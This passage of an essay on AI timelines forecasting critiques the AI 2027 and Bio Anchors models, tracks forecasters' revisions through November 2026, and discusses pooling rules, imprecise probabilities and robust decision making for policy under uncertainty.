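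The AI 2027 model's accelerating curve, with the effect of AI on research included, fitted the past worse than either of titotal's two curves. With one forecaster's median inputs, it reached that forecaster's threshold, a time horizon of 1.5 months, in mid-2026. METR's tasks can't measure a horizon that long, so nobody can rule this out directly. But in August 2026 the AI Futures Project still expected the easier AC milestone to come in the future, so the curve was almost certainly too fast.

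Kokotajlo and Lifland conceded several points in their reply and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, and that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output. They also dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, which was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal had pointed out that shorter delays make recent progress look faster than it was.

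The forecasters defended including effects for which there are no data, arguing that a forecast that ignored highly relevant factors would be worse. They also defended overruling a fitted curve by judgement. The model's second method began with the date at which AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. titotal found that the forecasters had entered the dates in the code by hand instead of using the curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores. They replied that a purely statistical fit would have been no better, since it levelled off at a score of about 0.5, while known solutions score 1.0.

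Forecasters have to fill the gaps with judgement, but the fitted curves then support the date much less than a reader would assume. Lifland accepted that the forecast hadn't prominently stated how much it relied on such judgements.

Past data may not test a model whose main effect is new. Suppose AI speeds up research by 10% today. Two years ago, the gain was 0.4% if it has been doubling every 5 months, or 2.5% if it has been doubling every 12 months. No record of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish these, so a model with either rate would fit the past equally well. Two years from now, however, research would be 3.8x as fast with the 5-month doubling time and 1.4x as fast with the 12-month one.

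The same is true of acceleration in the time horizon, for which METR (2026) notes there is little data. A forecaster can't learn the size of a new effect from data from before it appeared. The best available test is to predict the effect's first measurable signs and then check those predictions.

### Bio Anchors after six years

Bio Anchors' median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050, while most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. This difference alone doesn't prove Bio Anchors wrong, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and the newer forecasts may be too early. But its growth inputs can now be compared with measured values.

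In the February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and that it grew 10.7x. The measured figure combines 3.6x from compute and 3.0x from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the measured rate was 200%. Alexander concludes that this one input caused most of the error in the forecast.

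One of these numbers looks doubtful, since 3.6x appears as both the expected growth of effective compute and the measured growth of physical compute. Alexander took the comparison from Crox, but Crox's post gives 2.5x expected and about 12x measured. The lower expectation also fits Cotra's date better. Alexander puts the gap at about 12 orders of magnitude (OOM). Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6x a year (0.56 OOM) would close it in 22 years, by 2042, and growth of 2.5x a year (0.40 OOM) would close it in 30 years, by 2050. This estimate is rough, because the growth rates in both models change over time, and 0.40 is the slower of the two rates that Davidson expected.

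Crox's figures also reduce the share of the shortfall due to algorithms. Algorithms improved 3.0x a year instead of the expected 1.3x, a difference of 0.36 OOM a year. That is about three quarters of the total shortfall by Alexander's figures, but about half by Crox's. The rest came from physical compute, which also grew faster than expected.

According to Alexander, putting the measured growth rates into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. Crox's results are less favourable to that account:

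| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of present automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for slower growth in compute and algorithms from 2025 and got an average date of 2030, with scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035. The new estimate of present automation therefore moved the date more than the slower growth rates did, and it was a judgement. So the updated model's agreement with current opinion is weaker support for the original method than the review suggests.

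Cotra underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time for a transformative task because she thought researchers could improve faster on narrow benchmarks. Her other evidence, a summary of an older study of six fields, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. The measured rate was 3.0x a year, a halving time of about 7.6 months. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while frontier AI had many. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

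Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Bio Anchors for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute instead of distributions that change over time, which he thought made the forecast overconfident. Alexander agrees, and adds that with distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

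Hobbhahn was right about the missing ranges, but a range taken from the published estimates would not have been enough. Halving times of 13 and 36 months correspond to 0.28 and 0.10 OOM a year. Combined with the growth in compute implied by Crox's 2.5x, the faster rate closes a gap of 12 OOM in 2041 and the slower rate in 2051. Every estimate Cotra had was too slow, so no range pooled from them could have included the true value. She would have needed to widen the range well beyond her sources, on the grounds that none of them had measured progress in frontier AI.

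### How the predictions in AI 2027 fared

*AI 2027* predicted benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, among other things, so its authors could check its predictions as events unfolded. For each prediction they calculated a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Early in 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged the predictions within each category first, then across categories, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and they didn't want those to dominate the result. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

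In August 2026 they raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. The two gradings are not directly comparable, because the second left out the older predictions about benchmarks and compute and scored AI's effect on research differently. An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. The scenario was then only about five months old, so a one-month delay works out to a pace of roughly 83%. These were also the easiest predictions to verify.

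The average score can hide a miss on the speed-up of AI research, which the fast part of the scenario depends on. A critic noted that in the first grading, this speed-up was only 17% of what the authors had predicted, while data-centre construction and benchmark scores had raised the average. The authors attributed part of the shortfall to having since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting date. Revenue was 80% of the prediction in early 2026 and later exceeded it. The authors also got some qualitative points wrong. For example, they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead, but found a lead of two months at most.

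*Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as roughly what "an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", because Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and his colleagues' medians were later. If that description was right, the world should turn out slower than the scenario about four times in five. The forecasters should therefore have expected a pace below 1, and a pace of 65% to 90% doesn't mean that their forecast failed.

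In a new forecast based on the first grading, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The forecast assumes that the pace measured on the early predictions also applies to the later ones, most of which depend on AI speeding up research.

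By November, that assumption looked poor. Using METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, the authors calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. A few months earlier, this measure had been among those furthest behind. Either AI's contribution rose extraordinarily fast in between, or the estimates of it are too rough to use for grading a forecast.

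### How far a forecast should move

Forecasters ought to revise their forecasts when news arrives, but the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. If a forecaster expects to move a date earlier next month, there is no reason to wait. There is also a limit on size. If the stated ranges are right, then for the mean of the date

average total of the squared revisions = starting variance − remaining variance

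Suppose a forecast's standard deviation falls from 3 years to 2. The squared revisions should then add up to about 9 − 4 = 5, equivalent to a single revision of 2.2 years. If a forecaster's squared revisions regularly add up to far more than expected, the ranges were too narrow.

Published forecasts usually give medians, which allow a cruder check. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2036. If the median is later revised to a date before 2036, the chance of arrival by 2036 has risen above 50%. This should happen at most 20% of the time, because the revised probabilities have to average to the original 10%.

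Lifland's early forecasts come close to failing this check. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that his median year for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. All five revisions were towards earlier dates. The chance of that is one in 32 if the revisions are independent and equally likely to go in either direction. In 2021 he put the probability of AGI by 2036 at a little over 10%, but by mid-2024 his median was 2035.

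This suggests that his 2021 forecast gave too little weight to early dates, but it is only one person's record. The 2021 forecast was for transformative AI, and he later used a slightly different milestone. The revisions may also reflect his gradual response to one large surprise, the rapid progress of language models. He recalls that at first he discounted forecasts of early dates because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased towards them.

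### The AI Futures forecasts from 2025 to 2026

After the project published its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that its forecasters had moved their date from 2027 to around 2030 or later. This comparison was mostly wrong, because 2027 was the year the forecasters had thought most likely, while the later date was either a median or the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year is often earlier than the median. A fair account of how the forecasts changed has to use the same forecaster, milestone and statistic throughout.

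The project's milestones differ in difficulty. An AC replaces only programmers, while a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can replace all of a company's human researchers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which the project treats as AGI, matches or beats the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates below are the forecasters' personal medians, including their manual adjustments.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
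|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| AC | December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| AC | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| AC | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| SAR | August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| SAR | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

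(The December announcement gave Lifland's AC median as mid-2032, but the April update gives it as early 2032.)

During 2025 both forecasters moved to later dates, Lifland partly because of corrections to the April model. In 2026 they moved back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 timelines update* attributes the April 2026 revision mainly to METR's time horizon growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

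Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The requirement is supposed to be a fixed property of the milestone, and one impressive model is weak evidence about it. A forecaster who lowers the requirement whenever progress looks fast counts the same evidence twice, once in the rate of progress and again in the requirement.

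Kokotajlo's revisions between April 2025 and April 2026 were not unreasonably large. His TED-AI median moved later by about 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 years, and then earlier by 1.5. The squares of these changes add up to about 5, so a starting standard deviation of 2.2 years, which is modest for a forecast with a long tail, would have been enough to justify them.

The forecasts also changed in meaning. In August the authors said they had not made clear whether their forecasts allowed for deliberate efforts to slow AI down, and they chose to assume there would be none. A forecast that excludes such slowdowns should be earlier than one that includes them, so part of any difference between older and newer dates may come from this change.

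### The revision of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues now expect a SAR in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* reproduces a statement in which Lifland says his median for a SAR moved by about three years in less than three months.

The ranges published in August were for the AC, so comparing them with the new date takes an extra step. A SAR needs more than coding ability. If one arrives in 2027, an AC should exist by then too. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for the AC:

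| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three ranges include an AC by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo considered it slightly more likely than not. A lognormal curve through the 10th percentile and the median gives a probability of about a third for Halstead and a fifth for Lifland. A rise from a fifth to more than a half is large, but it could still occur up to 40% of the time with well-calibrated forecasts. The November news was therefore consistent with the August ranges for the AC.

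The model failed more clearly on an interim prediction. The authors read METR's findings as a 1.7x speed-up in progress due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. One such miss is not remarkable, since a forecaster who checks ten independent quantities has about a one in three chance of finding at least one in a range that had a 4% probability. METR's estimate is also uncertain enough that the true speed-up could be much smaller. But the model's later predictions depend mainly on the speed-up, so an error in it matters more than an error in, say, revenue.

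Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes by moving his forecast later, but such mistakes can also make a forecast too late. In 2025 he set his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, although the model gave December 2028, because he suspected errors he couldn't identify. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. If a SAR does arrive in 2027, the model's date will have been closer than his, though still too late.

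The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but not its full size. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He also thinks the forecasters should have made much of the change months earlier, because AI companies were already describing a similar pace. If he is right, the revision was partly predictable, which is a fault in the forecasting even if the new date is correct.

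The November dates come from several methods. Five simple extrapolations mostly put a SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. At least two of them extend Anthropic's own figures for how much AI helps its staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent methods would be. Another method kept only the runs of the August model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. Those runs had a median of February 2027.

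That filter discards more than 96% of the runs with Kokotajlo's inputs, and even more with the other authors' inputs. The remaining runs combine unusual values of several inputs, drawn from parts of the distributions that nobody chose with care. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later, because AI's contribution was growing more slowly at that point than in most of the surviving runs. The authors looked for the cause of the mismatch in both the inputs and the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

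## Deciding and reporting when no single distribution can be defended

A forecaster can check, weight and test every input and still end up with two reasonable pools that support opposite decisions. Suppose a government can buy a safety measure for 5 units. If the gap D is smaller than 3 OOM, the milestone comes early and the measure prevents a loss of 100 units; otherwise it achieves nothing. The measure is therefore worth buying if the chance of a gap smaller than 3 OOM is above 5%. For the three invented sources used earlier, that chance is 17% under the linear pool and 0.13% under the logarithmic pool.

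Forecasters can sometimes settle on one distribution by widening overconfident ranges or finding out why the sources disagree. When they can do neither, the choice of pooling rule effectively determines the decision, and someone who sees only the pooled number can't tell that it did.

### Sets of probabilities and probability boxes

One alternative is to keep every defensible distribution instead of merging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee. Each member has a complete probability function, and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs. The lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives to an event X are its lower and upper probabilities, and

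upper probability of X = 1 − lower probability of not-X

If the two pools are the committee's extremes, the chance of a gap below 3 OOM is between 0.13% and 17%. The range has no most likely point, so reporting it does not imply that 8% is a better estimate than 1%.

A probability box gives lower and upper bounds on the cumulative probability at every value of a quantity. The table shows two boxes for D, one around the two pools and the other around the three separate sources. The waits assume growth of 1.2 OOM a year.

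| Gap | Wait | Box around the two pools | Box around the three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 OOM | Under 2.5 years | 0.13% to 17% | About 0% to 50% |
| Below 6 OOM | Under 5 years | 50% | 0.13% to 99.87% |
| Below 9 OOM | Under 7.5 years | 83% to 99.87% | 50% to about 100% |

Both pools have their median at 6 OOM, so the box around them narrows to a point there. This implies that the median is known exactly, although the sources' medians range from 3 to 9 OOM. The box around the sources avoids this mistake, but it doesn't use their weights and is so wide that it rules out very little.

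A box is easy to publish but loses information about shape. The box around the sources allows a distribution with half its probability below 3 OOM and half above 9, which none of the sources proposed. A set of only the distributions people defend would exclude it. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* notes that the theory of sets of distributions can, to some extent, accommodate beliefs stated as intervals. A forecaster can therefore derive a box from a set but can't recover the set from the box.

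Boxes are also useful when nobody knows how two inputs depend on each other. Suppose there is a 17% chance that the gap is below 3 OOM and a 12% chance that growth exceeds 1.6 OOM a year. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2%. If their relationship is unknown, the chance of both could be anything from 0% to 12%. The forecaster doesn't have to guess a correlation, but in a model with many inputs the bounds can become too wide to guide any decision.

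### Applying the decision rules

The expected-value rule needs a single probability. With the linear pool, the government expects to lose 17 units without the measure, so buying it saves 12 on average. With the logarithmic pool, the expected loss is only 0.13, so buying the measure wastes about 4.9. If the government weights the two pools, the measure is worth buying when the linear pool gets at least 29% of the weight. But weighting them creates another pool, and someone has to defend the weights.

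The minimax-regret rule needs no probabilities. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best available option would have been in the same circumstances.

| Option | Regret if the gap is below 3 OOM | Regret if it is larger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Don't buy | 95 | 0 | 95 |

Under this rule, the government chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, so it buys. It would buy at any price below 50, even if the chance of a small gap were one in a million. A milder version of the rule calculates regret from the expected losses under each pool. The largest regret is then 4.9 for buying and 12 for not buying, so the government still buys, but it would pay at most about 8.6.

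Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules designed for sets of distributions. (The Γ in two of their names stands for the set.)

- Γ-maximin picks the option whose worst expected result is best. Buying costs 5 under either pool, while not buying could cost 17, so the government buys.
- Γ-maximax picks the option whose best expected result is best. Not buying could cost as little as 0.13, so the government doesn't buy.
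- Maximality rejects an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the set. Neither option is, so the government may do either.
- E-admissibility accepts any option that is best under at least one distribution. Each option is best under one of the pools, so again the government may do either.

Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose a cheaper measure costs 3 and halves the loss. It is better than the full measure if the chance of a small gap is below 4%, and better than doing nothing if the chance is above 6%. Neither alternative beats it across the whole range from 0.13% to 17%, so it is maximal. But it is not the best of the three at any probability, so it is not E-admissible.

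*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* presents maximality as a natural extension of the expected-value rule. Maximality is probably the rule most faithful to what the government knows, but it leaves the decision open. Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax settle the decision, but only by adding an attitude, which is caution for Γ-maximin and optimism for Γ-maximax. A government that uses either rule should disclose that this attitude determined its choice.

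### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND for problems of deep uncertainty. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), they start from the options instead of the probabilities and look for a plan that does reasonably well in many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

The people involved list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. For AI timelines, the uncertainties would include D and g, and the relationships would include T = D / g and more complicated alternatives. People with different goals can keep separate measures of success.

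A computer runs every option over many combinations of inputs, from hundreds to millions. It spreads these cases over the plausible values without assuming that some are more likely than others, and records how well each option does in each case.

Analysts can find the conditions in which an option fails by searching the results for what the failures have in common. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan missed its cost target in 120 of 200 cases. Three of the six uncertain inputs explained the failures, but only in combination: at least 10% less rain, less of that rain reaching the groundwater, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The agency could then discuss that combination instead of arguing about a climate forecast.

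**Compare regret.** For option j in future f,

regret(j, f) = best result any option achieves in f − result of j in f

Analysts sometimes divide the shortfall by the best result, because falling 100 dollars short matters more when the best option earns 200 dollars than when it earns a million.

Analysts then improve the options and repeat the process. The better options are often adaptive, meaning they include a plan to change course if certain signs appear. When the water agency kept its original plan but added a review every five years, failures fell from 120 to about 30.

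In their 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues tested policies for economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. One policy held emissions intensity steady whatever the cost. It did badly in futures where cutting pollution in poorer countries was about ten times as expensive as in the past. They then changed the policy so that governments would relax the target if it cost more than 1% of GDP. The new policy had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

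At that point they brought in probabilities. They calculated that each of the 51 bad futures would have to be nearly ten times as likely as an ordinary one before another policy became the better choice. The bad futures would then have a combined probability of about 19%, instead of the 2% they would have if all the futures were equally likely. When the model allowed for a sudden technological advance, the ratio fell to five and the combined probability to about 12%. Decision-makers only have to agree on whether the probability of the bad futures is above or below the threshold, not on its exact value.

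Nearly all of the linear pool's 17% comes from the source centred on 3. By the same calculation, the measure is worth buying if that source gets at least 10% of the weight. The government can therefore ask whether the argument behind that source has at least a one in ten chance of being right, which is a clearer question than which pooling rule to use.

Monitoring first may be better than deciding now whether to buy the measure. Suppose the government spends 1 unit on monitoring and buys the measure only if a warning sign appears, which happens in 80% of cases with a small gap and 10% of cases with a large one. The expected cost is about 5.5 under the linear pool and 1.5 under the logarithmic pool. The largest regret is 1.4, compared with 4.9 for buying now. Monitoring keeps its advantage as long as the warning appears in more than about 53% of cases with a small gap. But the warning has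 to appear early enough for the measure to work, and a gap below 3 OOM leaves less than two and a half years.

### Whether a decision commits you to a probability

Bayesians object that deciding without a single distribution only hides the probabilities. A government that buys the measure acts as if the chance of a small gap were at least 5%, and one that refuses acts as if it were at most 5%. Bayesians think it is more honest to state a probability and defend it.

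Lempert and colleagues accept the theory behind this objection, but they reverse the usual order by finding the threshold first and then asking people to judge the probability. This lets officials who put the chance at 6% and officials who put it at 60% support the same decision, because buying the measure only requires believing that the chance is at least 5%. People in a political dispute also tend to choose probabilities that support the policy they already want, but this is harder to do when the analysis has narrowed the question to one or two conditions.

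The objection is stronger when there are several decisions. Suppose one policy gains 15 if AI arrives early and loses 10 if it arrives late, while another loses 10 if AI arrives early and gains 15 if it arrives late. Together they gain 5 in either case. A government that puts the chance of early arrival anywhere from 20% to 80% may turn down both policies if it considers them separately, because each loses on average at some probabilities in that range. It would then miss a guaranteed gain of 5. The philosopher Adam Elga used this kind of sequence to argue that a rational person needs a single probability.

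Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not established this. Bradley, whose doctoral thesis defends sets of probabilities, also rejects the standard arguments for using a single probability, including the argument that anyone whose odds break the rules of probability will accept bets that are sure to lose. In practice, the government can avoid refusing both policies by considering them together. Maximality then rules out refusing both, since accepting both is better at every probability. But governments often don't know which choices they will face later, so this doesn't fully answer the objection.

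### Whether the result depends on the cases

Robust decision making starts without probabilities, but someone still has to decide which futures to include. Adding a single future can reverse a minimax-regret decision, even if nobody thinks that future is at all likely. Suppose an analyst adds one in which the measure backfires and buying it leaves the government 105 units worse off than not buying it. The largest regret from buying rises from 5 to 105, which is more than the 95 from not buying, so the government no longer buys the measure.

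Lempert and colleagues acknowledge this problem and others with Leonard Savage's original rule. People can manipulate the result by misrepresenting their views, and an opinion held by one person counts as much as one held by a thousand. Their remedy is to include too many futures rather than too few and then examine the ones that matter, because an implausible future can be removed later but a missing one may never be noticed. They also judge a policy by its regret across many futures instead of only the worst.

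An example from Making Good Decisions Without Predictions supports testing a wide range of assumptions. In 2007, the US Congress was considering whether to renew federal support for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office assumed that, without renewal, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack, and concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. A RAND team varied this payment from 0% to 100% of losses and found that renewal saved taxpayers money at almost any level above zero.

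This reply is more convincing when analysts use the cases to find a plan's weaknesses than when they count how often it fails. If a plan fails when growth exceeds 1.6 OOM a year, that remains true however many cases the analyst runs. But a statement such as "the plan fails in 2% of cases" depends on how the analyst chose the cases, and readers will almost certainly take the percentage for a probability. Reports should therefore emphasise the conditions in which a plan fails and explain how the analyst chose the cases behind any percentage.

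### Planning for uncertain AI timelines

Sarma and colleagues apply this approach to AGI, though they sort policies by argument rather than by simulation. They suggest using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Some preparations, such as building technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI arrives early, or waiting to see how AI affects jobs if it arrives late.

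The argument for preparing early depends on the estimated cost of preparation as much as on the timeline. A common form of the argument is that doing too little would do far more harm than doing too much. Sarma and colleagues point out that excessive precaution also does harm, for example by producing rules that favour large companies and by preventing research. These harms are hard to measure, so people may underestimate them. In the worked decision, raising the cost of the measure from 5 to 20 raises the threshold to 20%, and then neither pool justifies buying it.

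They also want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reassess. Their examples include AI that completes several-week software projects without help and the automation of more than half of AI research. Yet they warn against making the response automatic, because AI has already passed many milestones without much change in policy, and people dispute what each milestone means. A commitment to review the policy within a set time after such a development may be a reasonable compromise. Outsiders also have to be able to check whether the development has occurred, which is difficult for AI research inside companies that keep most of the evidence private.

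Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that when experts persistently disagree, the right response is a single, very broad distribution. The author's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Even people known for early forecasts give wide ranges. When the essay appeared, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His distribution implied a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability.

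The essay recommends a mixture of projects. Some should prepare for AI that arrives soon, when the world is least ready. Others, such as starting a research field or training new researchers, can take years to produce results. Projects for a late arrival should also depend less on today's companies, politicians and technology, which may have changed by then. In the essay's example, a book that needs about five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first.

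This is still ordinary expected-value reasoning with a wide pool, so the result depends on the forecast. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that a comparable milestone would arrive before 2028, which would leave the book with at most 35% to 65% of its value. At 35%, it would have to be about three times as valuable as the best short project to be worth writing, compared with 1.25 times on the essay's figures. The author thinks that someone's best option is often several times better than the next. A book that much better would be worth writing across these forecasts, but one only slightly better would be the right choice only if the milestone arrived late.

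### What a forecast should publish

In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts ranked making forecasts useful for action among the field's highest priorities. A single year gives little guidance for action. *Broad Timelines* notes that most people treat a named year as a deadline and consider the forecast wrong once it passes, even if that year was only a median. A forecaster should publish at least the following, shown here for the invented example.

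| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Result from each source | The chance of a gap below 3 OOM is 50%, 0.13% and about one in a billion |
| Pooling rule and weights | A linear pool with equal weights gives 17%, and a logarithmic pool gives 0.13% |
| Dependence assumptions | The sources share no data, and growth is 1.2 OOM a year whatever the gap |
| Conditions | No deliberate slowdown |
| What would change the answer | The measure is no longer worth buying if the first source's weight falls below 10% or the price rises above 17 |

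The separate results matter most because readers can apply their own weights to them. Publishing the result of a second pooling rule takes little extra work and shows whether the choice of rule matters.

The report should state its assumptions about dependence between sources and between inputs, including whether two sources used the same survey and whether the simulation drew the gap and the growth rate independently. If the forecaster guessed a correlation, the report should also give the results for a higher and a lower value.

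Conditions such as "no deliberate slowdown" can change what a forecast date means. A government considering a slowdown needs a forecast of what happens without one, and ideally another of what happens with one. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend forecasts that show how timelines would change under different policies, because officials can't tell from a probability alone whether their actions would affect it.

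The last row should name observations as well as assumptions. For example, a forecaster might write that growth in effective compute below 0.8 OOM over the next year would move the median later by a stated amount. Writing this down beforehand makes the result harder to reinterpret.
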